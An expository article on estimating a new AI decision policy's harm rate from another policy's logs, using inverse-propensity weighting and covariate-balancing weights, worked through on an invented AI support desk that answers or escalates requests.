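# Covariate-balancing weights for estimating how a new AI decision policy would perform from another policy's logs

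## Estimating a new policy's harm from another policy's logs

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well one decision rule would have performed, using data from a period when a different rule made the decisions. Advertising and recommendation companies use it to screen changes before releasing them to users, and medical researchers apply it to patient records. One method uses covariate-balancing weights. An analyst weights each past record so that the weighted records for each action resemble the cases in which the new rule would take that action. The estimate is the weighted average of the recorded outcomes.

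A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each available action in each case. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action for a given case. The logging policy is the one that was in use when the data were collected, and the target policy is the new one being evaluated. Covariates are whatever the system recorded about a case before it chose an action, such as message length or account age.

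Running the new policy on a random share of the traffic would measure its performance more directly, and weights are unnecessary when such a trial is quick and harmless. But trials are often slow and harmful. *Effective Evaluation Using Logged Bandit Feedback from Multiple Loggers* (Agarwal, Basu and colleagues, 2017) points out that a poor policy hurts the people in the trial, and that the traffic allows only a limited number of trials in a given time. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (Bottou, Peters and colleagues, 2012), which draws on work with the Bing search engine's advertising system, notes that a trial requires a finished implementation and typically takes a couple of months. An analyst can instead use an existing log to evaluate any number of candidate policies.

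### The outcomes that nobody recorded

An engineer can test a new image classifier by running it on old labelled pictures and counting the mistakes, because the correct labels don't depend on which classifier is running. Bottou and colleagues call this replaying the data. Replay fails for a system whose actions change what happens next. If a support system answered a customer's request itself, nobody can know what would have happened if a person had handled it. *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning* (2011) includes this limit in its definition of the problem, where the log contains only the outcome of the action taken.

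In an invented example, an AI system at a support desk either answers a request itself or escalates it to a person. Real support desks work in much the same way. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (Gupta, Rossell and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which an AI handles queries and passes them to human agents when its confidence is low. The escalation rule can change without anyone intending it. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) found that language-model agents differ widely in when they escalate, and that neither architecture nor scale predicts the difference, so a desk that swaps one model for another may end up with a new policy.

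The desk has logged 10,000 requests. The system recorded one covariate, a risk band, before each decision. A harm is any handling of a request that left the customer worse off, for example through wrong advice about a refund.

| Risk band | Requests | AI answered | Harms | Escalated to a person | Harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7,000 | 6,900 | 69 (1%) | 100 | 0 (0%) |
| Medium | 2,500 | 2,400 | 96 (4%) | 100 | 1 (1%) |
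| High | 500 | 475 | 95 (20%) | 25 | 2 (8%) |

In total, the logs contain 263 harms, a rate of 2.63%. The target policy is deterministic, with the AI answering all low-risk requests and a person handling the rest. We want to estimate how many harms per hundred requests this policy would have produced.

Averaging only the records in which the logged action matches the target policy's choice underestimates the policy's harm rate. There are 7,025 such records (6,900 low-risk answers, 100 medium-risk escalations and 25 high-risk ones), with 72 harms among them, which gives an estimate of 1.02%. This is too low because low-risk requests make up 98% of the matching records but only 70% of the desk's traffic. The target policy would escalate 3,000 requests, but only 125 matching records represent them, and the average gives each of those records no more weight than any other.

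Bottou and colleagues retell a famous medical example of the same mistake. Treatment succeeded in 78% of 350 kidney stone patients who had open surgery and 83% of 350 who had a less invasive procedure. Yet surgery had the higher success rate for both small stones (93% against 87%) and large ones (73% against 69%). Doctors had mostly given the less invasive procedure to patients with small stones, who do well with either treatment. Weighting the success rate for each stone size by that size's share of all 700 patients reverses the result, to about 83% for surgery and 78% for the other procedure.

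Language-model systems produce logs with the same defect. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a router, which decides which of several models receives a query. If the router sent harder queries to the larger model, simply comparing averages can make the larger model look worse. *Causal LLM Routing* (2025) trains routers on such logs and corrects for the skewed assignment during training.

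### What has to be true

Some notation makes the target precise. Write $X$ for a case's covariates, $A$ for the action the system took and $Y$ for the recorded outcome, here 1 for a harm and 0 otherwise. Write $Y(a)$ for the outcome the case would have had under action $a$. With $\pi(a\mid x)$ for the target policy's probability of action $a$ in a case with covariates $x$, the policy value is

$$V(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_a \pi(a\mid X)\,Y(a)\Big],$$

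the average outcome if the target policy had acted on every case. At the support desk it is a harm rate, so lower is better. The logging policy's probability $\pi_0(a\mid x)$ is the propensity of action $a$.

The log doesn't contain most of the terms in that sum, so estimating them requires assumptions. *Kernel weighted importance sampling for off-policy evaluation in contextual bandits* (Spear, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ones: no hidden confounding, consistency and positivity (also called overlap).

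No hidden confounding means that no unrecorded factor influenced both the action and the outcome. Formally, $Y(a)\perp A\mid X$ for every action $a$, which means that among cases with the same covariates, the action chosen carries no information about how the case would have turned out under any given action. Suppose for now that, within each risk band, chance alone decided which of the desk's requests went to a person. The assumption then holds by construction. In the kidney-stone data, it holds only if stone size alone influenced the doctors' choice of treatment, and the data can't show whether it did. As Bottou and colleagues remark, the problem is the confounders nobody knows about.

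Overlap means that the logging policy had a positive chance of taking any action the target policy could take in the same case, that is, $\pi_0(a\mid x)>0$ wherever $\pi(a\mid x)>0$. Whoever runs the logging policy can guarantee this by keeping every action's probability above a small floor, as Agarwal and colleagues note. Overlap is weak when some of these probabilities are positive but small, as at the desk, where a medium-risk request had a 4% chance of reaching a person and a high-risk request had a 5% chance. *The Balancing Act in Causal Inference* (Ben-Michael, Feller and colleagues, 2021) also gives a stronger condition for the two-treatment case, which requires the average of one divided by the propensity to be finite so that rare assignments cannot have undue influence.

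Consistency, $Y=Y(A)$, means that the outcome depends on the action and not on which policy chose it. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, consider this assumption reasonable for a home page with a single recommendation slot and no interaction between users. They expect problems with it in feeds with several slots and on social platforms, where what one user sees affects another.

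The consistency assumption may fail at the support desk. The logging policy sent 225 requests to people, and the target policy would send 3,000, about thirteen times as many. If the staff stays the same size, customers will wait longer and agents will rush, so the harm rates after escalation may differ from those in the table. Weighting cannot correct for this because the log includes no period when agents had that much work. Any estimate from the log therefore assumes that the desk has hired enough people to handle the extra requests.

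### How AI logs depart from the textbook

Estimation is easier when the system records its propensity, the probability it gave to the chosen action, each time it acts. The method in *Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015) assumes such a log, in which each record contains the case, the action, the outcome and the probability of that action. An engineer who controls the logging policy can easily record these probabilities when there are two possible actions, but this is harder with a large catalogue. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026), in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms*, report that universal logging of propensities is not standard practice in technology firms, because the computation is demanding and many algorithms draw an item at random without calculating its probability. They also note that most cloud-hosted open-weight language models, and some closed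 ones, can return the log-probabilities of the tokens in a reply. These give the propensity of the reply, though it is tiny for any particular reply.

Many systems do not randomise. In the customer-service agent of *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (2026), signals from the conversation trigger a proposal to hand off to a human, and a deterministic rule with set thresholds decides whether the handoff happens. Under such a rule, every propensity is 0 or 1. *Cross-Domain Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits* (2026) states that existing methods cannot evaluate actions missing from the log when the logging policy is completely deterministic.

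People can also override the AI's decisions. Suppose a supervisor skims the queue and escalates requests whose tone is alarming, but nobody records the tone. The 25 high-risk requests that reached a person are then the worst in the high-risk band, and their 8% harm rate overstates the rate for an ordinary high-risk request if it were escalated. The supervisor's choices bias the comparison as the doctors' choices did in the kidney-stone study, except that the doctors' reason was in the data. An override flag in the log would at least show which records to distrust.

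In large systems, even an "action" can be hard to define. *Beyond IPS* (Malmir, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes advertising at Meta, where auctions, filters and business rules come between a ranking model's choice and what the user sees. Those steps are not logged, and the data come from a mixture of production policies that changes over time. Malmir and colleagues conclude that propensities there are usually neither logged nor well defined, and they model the outcome instead.

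Combining logs from several policies can increase an estimator's variance, even when every propensity is recorded. Agarwal and colleagues give a toy example with one record from each of two logging policies, one similar to the target policy and one very different. Dropping the record from the dissimilar policy cuts the variance of the standard estimator from 64.27 to 4.27.

### Inverse-propensity weighting

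The standard estimator repairs the shortcut of counting agreeing records. Each record gets a weight equal to the target policy's probability of the logged action divided by its propensity, and the estimate is the average weighted outcome:

$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n w_i\,Y_i,\qquad w_i=\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\ \text{ at }\ a=A_i,\ x=X_i.$$

To see why it works, take the expected value of one term. A case with covariates $x$ arrives with probability $P(x)$, and the logging policy takes action $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a\mid x)$, so

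$$\mathbb{E}[wY]=\sum_x P(x)\sum_a \pi_0(a\mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a\mid x)}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,a]=\sum_x P(x)\sum_a \pi(a\mid x)\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,a].$$

The propensity cancels. Dividing by it is possible because overlap makes it nonzero for every action that the target policy would take. The final expression contains $\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,a]$, the average outcome among cases with covariates $x$ that received action $a$, but the policy value is defined by $\mathbb{E}[Y(a)\mid x]$, the average outcome if every case with covariates $x$ had received it. The two are equal under consistency and no hidden confounding. So with correct propensities the estimator is unbiased, meaning that its errors average to zero over repeated logs.

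For the desk, an analyst can take the propensities from the observed shares. The AI answered 6,900 of 7,000 low-risk requests, so each of those records gets a weight of 7,000/6,900, or 1.014. People took 100 of 2,500 medium-risk requests, for a weight of 25, and 25 of 500 high-risk ones, for a weight of 20. Records that disagree with the target policy get zero. The harms then add up to

$$69\times1.014+1\times25+2\times20=135,$$

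and dividing by 10,000 gives an estimated harm rate of 1.35%. On this estimate the target policy would roughly halve the harm, from 2.63%. The shortcut's 1.02% had made it look better still.

Propensities estimated from observed shares can work better than the true probabilities in the system's code. In *Efficient Counterfactual Learning from Bandit Feedback*, Narita (2018) found narrower confidence intervals with estimated propensities than with the true ones, because an estimate adapts to chance variation in the sample. However, estimated propensities can also add bias. In a simulated example from Kallus (2017), *Balanced Policy Evaluation and Learning*, the estimator had almost no bias and a typical error of 2.21 with the true propensities. With estimated ones, the typical error fell to 0.57, but most of the remaining error was bias.

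The best evidence that reweighting works outside simulations comes from logs designed for it. Bottou and colleagues randomly varied the thresholds that ads on Bing had to clear for a prominent position, and recorded 22 million result pages over five weeks. They reweighted those pages to predict the effect of lower thresholds, and the prediction closely matched the results from a separate stream of traffic in which thresholds were about 18% lower. However, the confidence intervals widened sharply for thresholds outside the randomised range.

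### Three records

Three records of escalations that went wrong, one medium-risk and two high-risk, account for 65 of the 135 weighted harms at the desk, or 48% of the estimate. Without the medium-risk harm, the estimate would be 1.10%, and a second one would have raised it to 1.60%.

The variance can be worked out. For an outcome that is either 0 or 1, the formula in Agarwal and colleagues becomes, with a single logging policy,

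$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat V_{\text{IPW}})=\frac1n\Big(\sum_x P(x)\sum_a\frac{\pi(a\mid x)^2}{\pi_0(a\mid x)}\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid x,a]-V(\pi)^2\Big).$$

With the desk's own rates, the double sum is 0.007 for low-risk requests, 0.063 for medium-risk and 0.080 for high-risk, so the high-risk band produces more than half of the variance with only 5% of the traffic. The standard error is about 0.39 percentage points, and a rough 95% interval runs from 0.6% to 2.1%. It is encouraging that the interval excludes the logged 2.63%, but the estimate rests on so few harms that the usual normal approximation is not very reliable.

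A quicker measure of the same trouble is the effective sample size, the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares:

$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{\big(\sum_i w_i\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}=\frac{10{,}000^2}{79{,}601}\approx 1{,}256.$$

On the usual interpretation, 10,000 weighted records provide about as much information as 1,256 records from a desk that ran the target policy. This equivalent number would be 10,000 if all the weights were equal and 1 if a single record had all the weight.

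The effective sample size is convenient, but its theoretical basis is weak. Elvira, Martino and Robert (2018), in *Rethinking the Effective Sample Size*, traced the formula's derivation to a 1992 technical report, filled in the missing steps and concluded that it is hard to call even a reasonable approximation. They consider its worst flaw to be that the result can never exceed the actual number of records, even though a well-chosen logging policy can give a more precise estimate than running the target policy itself. Another flaw is that the formula uses only the weights, so it gives the same value for every outcome, even though the same weights can work well for one outcome and very badly for another. Survey statisticians use an equivalent measure, Kish's design effect, and *balance* (2023), a paper on a software package for survey weights, states that this measure assumes no correlation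 between weights and outcome.

The desk violates that assumption because its high-risk escalations have both large weights and a high harm rate. About 900 records collected under the target policy would give the same standard error of 0.39 points, so 1,256 is somewhat too high.

### Taming the weights

Two common modifications try to reduce the variance. Self-normalisation divides by the sum of the weights in place of the number of records:

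$$\hat V_{\text{SN}}=\frac{\sum_i w_iY_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Statisticians call the plain estimator Horvitz–Thompson and the self-normalised one Hájek. *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) brought the self-normalised estimator into learning from logs. Self-normalising doesn't change the estimate for the desk, because weights from observed shares already sum to 10,000. Suppose instead that the system's code had specified a 4.5% probability of escalation for medium-risk requests and the observed 4% had arisen by chance. Weights based on the 4.5% would sum to only 9,722, giving a plain estimate of 1.32% and a self-normalised estimate of 1.36%.

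Self-normalisation introduces a small bias that vanishes as the log grows, and it is not the best correction available. Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, proved that subtracting a well-chosen constant from every outcome before weighting, and adding it back afterwards, gives an error at least as small in large samples. They expect the biggest gains where the two policies differ a lot. The policies at the desk do differ a lot, but the reduction in variance there is less than 0.2%, because the difficulty is three rare harms with large weights, which subtracting a constant does little to address.

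Clipping limits the large weights directly. Malmir and colleagues cap every weight at a maximum, while Kallus describes a version that puts a floor under the propensities. The two are equivalent for a deterministic target policy. With a cap of 10, the desk's estimate falls to 1.00%, because 125 escalated records now represent 1,250 requests instead of the 3,000 they should. The effective sample size rises from 1,256 to about 3,470, so anyone who checked only that diagnostic would wrongly conclude that the estimate had improved.

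Bottou and colleagues clip more drastically, setting any weight above the limit to zero, but they also account for what they dropped. With a limit of 10, only the low-risk records keep their weight, and they contribute 0.70%. These records represent 70% of the requests, and the other 30% could have gone entirely well or entirely badly, so the policy value lies between 0.70% and 30.70%, before any allowance for sampling error. Bottou and colleagues treat a range this wide as a reason to change how the data are collected, which at the desk would mean sending more medium- and high-risk requests to people at random. Douglas and colleagues show how much the logging policy can matter. In their simulation of a recommender with 10,000 possible items, 1,000 records from a well-aimed policy gave as accurate an estimate as 100,000 from one that chose uniformly at random.

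An analyst who has only the old log has to rely on better weights. This is easy when the only covariate is a risk band with three levels, because weights computed from the observed shares reproduce the desk's mix of 7,000, 2,500 and 500 requests exactly. A real log has dozens of covariates, and few cases match on all of them, so the analyst has to fit a model of the propensities and divide by its output. Dividing by a small propensity magnifies small errors. Ben-Michael and colleagues give the example of two cases with a true propensity of 0.05, for which a model returns 0.01 and 0.09. One case then gets nine times the weight of the other, though both should count equally. The fitted weights may also fail to reproduce the intended mix of cases. Balancing weights avoid the division because they are chosen directly to reproduce that mix. The practical question is whether they give a more accurate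 harm rate from the same few escalated records.

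## Computing weights that balance the covariates

An analyst computes a balancing weight for each of the desk's 225 logged escalations so that, once weighted, they resemble the 3,000 requests the target policy would escalate. The analyst weights the AI-answered records separately to resemble the 7,000 low-risk requests.

Two groups of requests can be similar in some ways but not others, so the analyst has to decide which similarities matter. Splitting the error of a weighted estimate into its parts helps with this decision.

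### Where the error comes from

Take one action group, the escalated requests, and give its records weights $w_i$ that sum to 1. Let $m(x)=\mathbb{E}[Y\mid X=x,A=\text{escalate}]$ be the harm rate among escalated requests with covariates $x$. This is the outcome function. Each recorded outcome is then $Y_i=m(X_i)+\varepsilon_i$, where the noise $\varepsilon_i$ averages zero. Under consistency and no hidden confounding, the quantity to estimate is the average of $m$ over the $N=3{,}000$ requests that the target policy would escalate. The error is

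$$\sum_i w_iY_i-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N m(X_j)=\underbrace{\sum_i w_i\,m(X_i)-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^N m(X_j)}_{\text{imbalance in }m}+\underbrace{\sum_i w_i\varepsilon_i}_{\text{weighted noise}}.$$

Ben-Michael and colleagues base their account of balancing on this decomposition, adding a third term for chance differences between the cases at hand and the wider population. If the analyst sets the weights without looking at the outcomes, the noise averages to zero and the bias equals the imbalance in $m$. The noise has variance $\sum_i w_i^2\sigma^2(X_i)$, where $\sigma^2(x)$ is the variance of the outcome among escalated cases with covariates $x$, so a few large weights can make it high. The expected squared error is the squared bias plus this variance, and reducing one often means accepting more of the other.

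Nobody knows $m$, but an analyst can guard against many candidates at once. Suppose that $m(x)=\beta_0+\sum_k\beta_k\phi_k(x)$, where the $\phi_k$ are functions of the covariates that the analyst has listed, such as account age or its square. Write $\bar\phi_k$ for the average of $\phi_k$ over the 3,000 target requests. Because the weights sum to 1, $\beta_0$ cancels and

$$\text{bias}=\sum_k\beta_k\Big(\sum_i w_i\phi_k(X_i)-\bar\phi_k\Big),\qquad |\text{bias}|\le\sum_k|\beta_k|\,\delta_k$$

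if the weights bring each $\phi_k$ within a tolerance $\delta_k$ of its target. Exact balance removes the bias whatever the coefficients are. Propensities appear nowhere in this argument, so the weights can be far from the inverse-propensity weights and still give an unbiased estimate. The argument depends on the list, however. If $m$ contains a curve or an interaction that the analyst left out, any imbalance in it goes straight into the estimate.

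### From survey calibration to causal inference

Survey statisticians had faced the same problem much earlier. A pollster whose sample has too few young people can weight it to match the population's age shares, which are known from the census. Raking, which goes back to Deming and Stephan in 1940, does this for several characteristics, matching the shares of each one separately. Deville and Särndal generalized such adjustments in 1992. The resulting weights, called calibration weights, reproduce the known population totals while staying as close as possible to the survey's original weights by some measure of distance.

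Hainmueller (2012), in *Entropy Balancing for Causal Effects*, applied the idea to comparisons of a treated and an untreated group. The analyst reweights one group so that its covariates have the same means as the other's, and the same variances or higher moments if desired. Usually many sets of weights achieve this, and entropy balancing picks the one with the highest entropy, which is the closest to equal weights. Zhao and Percival (2015), in *Entropy balancing is doubly robust*, identify the method as a special case of survey calibration with entropy as the measure of distance. Hainmueller and Xu present their Stata package, *ebalance*, as a tool for reweighting surveys as well as for causal comparisons.

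Zubizarreta's stable balancing weights, from 2015, minimise the variance of the weights in place of maximising entropy, and allow a tolerance on each covariate. Wang and Zubizarreta (2017), in *Minimal Dispersion Approximately Balancing Weights*, cover both methods with one optimisation problem. With the usual restrictions on the weights, it is

$$\min_w\ \sum_i f(w_i)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\Big|\sum_i w_i\phi_k(X_i)-\bar\phi_k\Big|\le\delta_k\ \text{for every }k,\qquad \sum_i w_i=1,\quad w_i\ge0.$$

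Setting $f(w)=w\log w$ and every $\delta_k=0$ gives entropy balancing. Setting $f(w)=(w-1/r)^2$, where $r$ is the number of records in the group, gives stable balancing weights. Both versions of $f$ are convex, so a solver can find the best weights whenever some set of weights satisfies the constraints. Because the outcomes don't appear in the problem, the analyst can compute the weights before looking at any harms and reuse them for another outcome such as handling time.

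Researchers had found that slight errors in the form of the propensity model could bias the results substantially. To address this, Imai and Ratkovic (2014), in *Covariate balancing propensity score*, keep the model, usually a logistic regression, but choose its coefficients so that the resulting weights balance the covariates. Cousineau, Verter and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating causal effects with optimization-based methods*, distinguish the exact version of this method, which uses only the balance equations, from a version that also fits the model to predict which cases received the treatment.

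"Calibration" has a different meaning in machine learning, where a classifier is calibrated if events it gives a 20% probability happen 20% of the time. Calibration weights match the chosen totals by construction, but recalibrating predicted probabilities doesn't guarantee balance. Suppose a propensity model gave every request at the desk a 2.25% chance of escalation. It would be perfectly calibrated, because people took 225 of the 10,000 requests. Yet each escalation would get an inverse-propensity weight of 44.4, so the 125 medium- or high-risk escalations would represent 5,556 requests when they should represent 3,000.

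### The propensity model inside the weights

Entropy balancing contains a propensity model, although its definition never refers to one. To see this, attach a multiplier $\theta_k$ to each balance constraint and set the derivative with respect to each weight to zero. This gives $\log w_i=\text{constant}+\sum_k\theta_k\phi_k(X_i)$, so

$$w_i=\frac{\exp\big(\theta\cdot\phi(X_i)\big)}{\sum_l\exp\big(\theta\cdot\phi(X_l)\big)}.$$

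The 225 unknown weights have become one coefficient for each function on the list. The solver finds the coefficients by minimising

$$\log\sum_i\exp\big(\theta\cdot\phi(X_i)\big)-\theta\cdot\bar\phi+\sum_k\delta_k|\theta_k|,$$

which mathematicians call the dual of the original problem. With zero tolerances the last term disappears, and setting the derivative to zero gives back the balance constraints.

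Inverse-propensity weighting can lead to the same formula. The correct weight for a logged escalation is proportional to how common such cases are among the target requests, divided by how common they are among the logged escalations. A logistic regression that distinguishes the two groups models the logarithm of that ratio as a linear function of the covariates, so the weights are again exponential. Zhao and Percival show that entropy balancing fits this logistic model with a different loss function, choosing the coefficients that make the weighted covariates match rather than those that best predict group membership, as standard maximum likelihood does. The exact version of Imai and Ratkovic's method gives the same weights as entropy balancing when it uses a logistic model with a constant term and aims at a fixed group like this one, because the two methods then solve the same equations.

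Zhao and Percival also proved that entropy balancing is doubly robust, which means that as the log grows, the estimate converges to the right answer if either the logistic model is correct or the expected outcome is linear in the functions on the list. The analyst doesn't have to know which of the two conditions holds.

Stable balancing weights imply a different propensity model, in which the weight is a linear function of the $\phi_k$, with negative values set to zero. Ben-Michael and colleagues consider this kind of difference secondary, because any of these methods converges to the inverse-propensity weights if the list of functions is rich enough. The differences can be large when the list is short.

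The tolerances enter the dual problem through the same penalty that lasso regression uses to shrink coefficients, often to exactly zero. Wang and Zubizarreta conclude that loosening the tolerances regularises the hidden propensity model. A covariate that lies within its tolerance without any adjustment gets a coefficient of zero and has no effect on the weights. If a covariate has a large coefficient, relaxing its tolerance a little would make the weights much more even.

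### Matching the average risk

Suppose the desk's analyst codes the risk bands as 0, 1 and 2 and treats the score like any other numerical covariate. The logged escalations (100 low-risk, 100 medium-risk and 25 high-risk) have a mean score of 0.67. The target is

$$\frac{2{,}500\times1+500\times2}{3{,}000}=\frac76\approx1.17.$$

Entropy balancing gives the three bands relative weights of $1$, $t$ and $t^2$, where $t=e^\theta$. The mean score is right when

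$$\frac{100t+2\times25t^2}{100+100t+25t^2}=\frac76,\qquad\text{or}\qquad 5t^2-4t-28=0,$$

so $t=2.8$ and the relative weights are 1, 2.8 and 7.84. Minimum-variance weights rise in a straight line instead, with relative values of 1, 5.5 and 10. A third option is to match the shares of all three bands, which gives the low-risk escalations no weight at all.

| Weights on the 225 escalations | Low / medium / high share | Harm rate if escalated | Overall harm rate | Effective sample size | Standard error (escalated) |
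|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 44% / 44% / 11% | 1.33% | 1.10% | 225 | 0.7 points |
| Entropy, mean score matched | 17% / 49% / 34% | 3.21% | 1.66% | 137 | 1.9 points |
| Minimum variance, mean score matched | 11% / 61% / 28% | 2.83% | 1.55% | 144 | 1.6 points |
| All three shares matched | 0% / 83% / 17% | 2.17% | 1.35% | 124 | 1.2 points |

The overall harm rate combines the 30% of requests that are escalated with the 70% that the AI answers. The AI-answered requests contribute 0.70 percentage points in every row, because their target mean score is 0 and nonnegative weights can match that only if all the weight is on low-risk records, which have a 1% harm rate.

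Both sets of mean-balancing weights match the target mean score exactly, but both overstate the harm. They give too much weight to low-risk and high-risk requests and too little to those in between. This would not cause bias if harm rose linearly with the score, but the recorded harm rates after escalation are 0%, 1% and 8% for low-, medium- and high-risk requests. In percentage points, these rates follow the curve $m(r)=3r^2-2r$, where $r$ is the score. Because the mean score is balanced, the bias is three times the imbalance in the mean of $r^2$. The target mean of $r^2$ is 1.5, but it is 1.85 under entropy balancing and 1.72 under minimum-variance weights, so the estimates are too high by 1.04 and 0.67 percentage points.

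Entropy balancing's double robustness doesn't help here, because both its outcome model and its weight model are wrong. The outcome function is curved, and the correct weights for the three bands are in the ratio 0 : 25 : 20, which no exponential function of the score can produce.

An analyst comparing effective sample sizes would prefer the two mean-balanced estimates, at 137 and 144 against 124, even though they are wrong. They also have larger standard errors, because they put more weight on the high-risk records, where outcomes vary most. The standard errors in the last column come from the variance formula for the noise, with the recorded harm rates taken as true. With three harms in the data, they are all large compared with the gaps between the estimates. A log a hundred times as long would shrink them tenfold but would not reduce the errors of 1.04 and 0.67 points.

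Adding the squared score to the list corrects both methods. The shares must now give a mean score of 7/6 and a mean square of 1.5, and with three bands, only a mix of 0%, 83% and 17% does both. Entropy balancing and minimum-variance weighting then both give 2.17% for escalated requests and 1.35% overall. Exponential weights can approach the required zero but never reach it, so entropy-balancing software may keep increasing its coefficients without converging. Dropping the 100 low-risk escalations beforehand avoids this, and with two bands left, matching the mean score is enough.

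Most methods forbid negative weights, and the AI-answered group shows why. If an analyst allowed them and balanced only the mean score, the minimum-variance solution would give every high-risk record a negative weight, and the estimated harm rate for low-risk requests would be 0.52%, although the recorded rate is 1%. Nonnegative weights that sum to 1 always keep an estimate within the range of the recorded outcomes. Ben-Michael and colleagues think negative weights probably mean that the list of functions is too short, and they usually prefer lengthening the list to simply forbidding negative weights. Here, adding the squared score to the list also brings the estimate back to 1%.

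### Choosing what to balance

Choosing which functions of the covariates to balance amounts to an assumption about outcomes, even though the analyst chooses them without seeing any outcomes. *Outcome Assumptions and Duality Theory for Balancing Weights* (Bruns-Smith and Feller, 2022) starts from the case with no assumption, where only the exact ratio of the target and logged distributions controls the bias. For any other weights, some outcome function makes the bias arbitrarily large. Once the analyst assumes a class of outcome functions, the minimum-variance weights are always a rescaled and shifted function from that class. Linear outcomes lead to linear weights and quadratic outcomes to quadratic weights. If the analyst assumes only that the outcome function is bounded, the optimal weights are the true ratio cut off above and below, which is a theoretical argument for a form of clipping.

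For a linear class, the minimum-variance balancing weights give the same estimate as linear regression. A straight line fitted to the 225 escalated records gives 2.83% at a score of 7/6, exactly matching the weighted estimate. The line predicts harm rates of −0.67%, 2.33% and 5.33% for the three bands. An analyst who plotted the line would notice the negative rate, but one who looked only at the weights could easily miss the bad fit because the weights look reasonable.

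Interactions between covariates need the same care as nonlinear effects. Suppose that half of the target requests come from new accounts and half concern refunds, and that the weighted log has the same two shares. All the refund requests in the target group might come from new accounts, while none in the log do. Both covariates balance, but if refund requests from new accounts are the dangerous cases, the estimate does not reflect that danger at all.

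Ben-Michael and colleagues note that balancing every interaction of categorical covariates would remove the bias for any outcome function. This is impractical because twenty yes-or-no covariates have more than a million combinations, and the desk has only 225 escalations. They therefore require close balance on single covariates and progressively looser balance on higher-order interactions, assuming that these usually matter less. Kernel methods extend the balancing to infinitely many smooth functions of the covariates.

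Wang and Zubizarreta prove that the loss from balancing more functions than necessary is bounded, because a tolerance limits how many constraints affect the weights. But the bound contains unspecified constants, so an analyst can't use it to determine whether forty functions are too many for 225 records.

A long list also makes overlap harder to achieve. Bruns-Smith and Feller propose measuring overlap by the smallest worst-case bias that any weights could reach for the assumed class. They tried this on data from a childcare programme for infants with low birth weight, reweighting 608 children outside the programme to represent 139 in it. They assumed a class of smooth functions, with a constant $B$ limiting how large and irregular the functions could be. The worst-case bias was $0.102B$ with equal weights and $0.089B$ with the best possible ones. An intermediate set reached $0.090B$ while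 raising the variance by 35%, compared with 70% for the best set, so the last small reduction in bias doubled the increase in variance. More importantly, even the best weights removed only about an eighth of the worst-case bias.

Wainstein and Bai (2026), in *Targeted Function Balancing*, question whether an analyst should balance so much. Only imbalance in $m$ causes bias, and balancing every covariate guards against many possible forms of $m$. Their method first estimates $m$ by regression and then balances functions close to that estimate, using the regression's uncertainty to set how close. It deliberately leaves imbalance in covariates that have little influence on the outcome. At the desk, minimum-variance weights that balance only the rates of 0%, 1% and 8% give the correct 2.17% with an effective sample size of 201, although their mean score is 0.86 rather than the target of 1.17.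 But those rates come from the same three harms that the weights are supposed to help interpret, so the example is circular, and the standard error does not improve. The approach looks more useful where many covariates are irrelevant and there are enough outcomes to identify them.

### Choosing the tolerance

Exact balance may be impossible, or possible only with extreme weights. Allowing a tolerance makes the weights more even in exchange for some bias. Suppose the desk's analyst requires the weighted means of the score and its square to be within 0.1 of their targets. The minimum-variance weights then give a mean score of 1.07 and a mean square of 1.56. The resulting harm rate for escalated requests is 2.53%, with an effective sample size of 165. The mean square is within its tolerance without any adjustment, so its coefficient in the dual is zero.

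The bias is 0.37 points. The bound derived earlier is $2\times0.1+3\times0.1=0.5$ points, or 0.15 points in the overall harm rate, because escalations make up 30% of requests. An analyst can also use the bound to choose the tolerances. To keep the overall bias below 0.05 points, both would have to be about 0.03. Choosing them this way requires some idea of how strongly each function affects harm, but that is a better basis for a tolerance than a conventional number.

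At the desk, the analyst accepts some bias and the standard error still rises, from 1.2 to 1.4 points. This happens because the optimisation treats all records as equally noisy and puts more weight on the high-risk ones, which are noisier. The increase is again not visible in the effective sample size.

Wang and Zubizarreta propose an automatic rule for choosing the tolerance. For each candidate, the analyst computes the weights once, draws bootstrap samples from the log (random samples of its records, drawn with replacement) and measures how well the same weights balance the covariates in those samples. The rule selects the tolerance with the smallest average imbalance. They reason that correct inverse-propensity weights would roughly balance any sample from the population, unlike weights fitted to the quirks of one log.

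The rule for choosing the tolerance was tested on 1,000 datasets simulated from the records of critically ill patients, some of whom had received a heart catheter. The comparison used 23 covariates because exact balance on all 75 was impossible in most of the datasets. With good overlap, exact and approximate balance performed about equally well. With poor overlap, exact balance had no solution for the effect on all patients. For the effect on treated patients, the typical error of minimum-variance weights fell from 0.18 with exact balance to 0.07 with the tuned tolerance. The evidence favours approximate balance when overlap is poor, but Ben-Michael and colleagues still call automatic selection an open question with limited support.

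In *How Balanced Should Causal Covariates Be?*, Kaul and Kim (2025) criticise the rule because it lacks guarantees and requires a separate bootstrap for every covariate at every candidate tolerance. They derive confidence intervals that hold for a log of any size. In a simple version, similar to the desk calculation above, the error is at most $k$ times the largest covariate imbalance, plus a term for uncertainty in the target means, where $k$ bounds the sum of the absolute coefficients in the outcome function. Their full method tightens this interval by jointly choosing the weights and the trade-off between balance and evenness.

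Two of their simulations show why no single tolerance suits every log. In one, 5% of the treated group belong to a subgroup that makes up half of the population and responds in the opposite way from the rest, so an accurate estimate needs very large weights on those few people. In the other, 5% of the participants have covariates exactly at the population average but respond unusually, so large weights on them make the estimate inaccurate. A fixed tolerance that worked in one simulation failed in the other, while Kaul and Kim's method worked in both.

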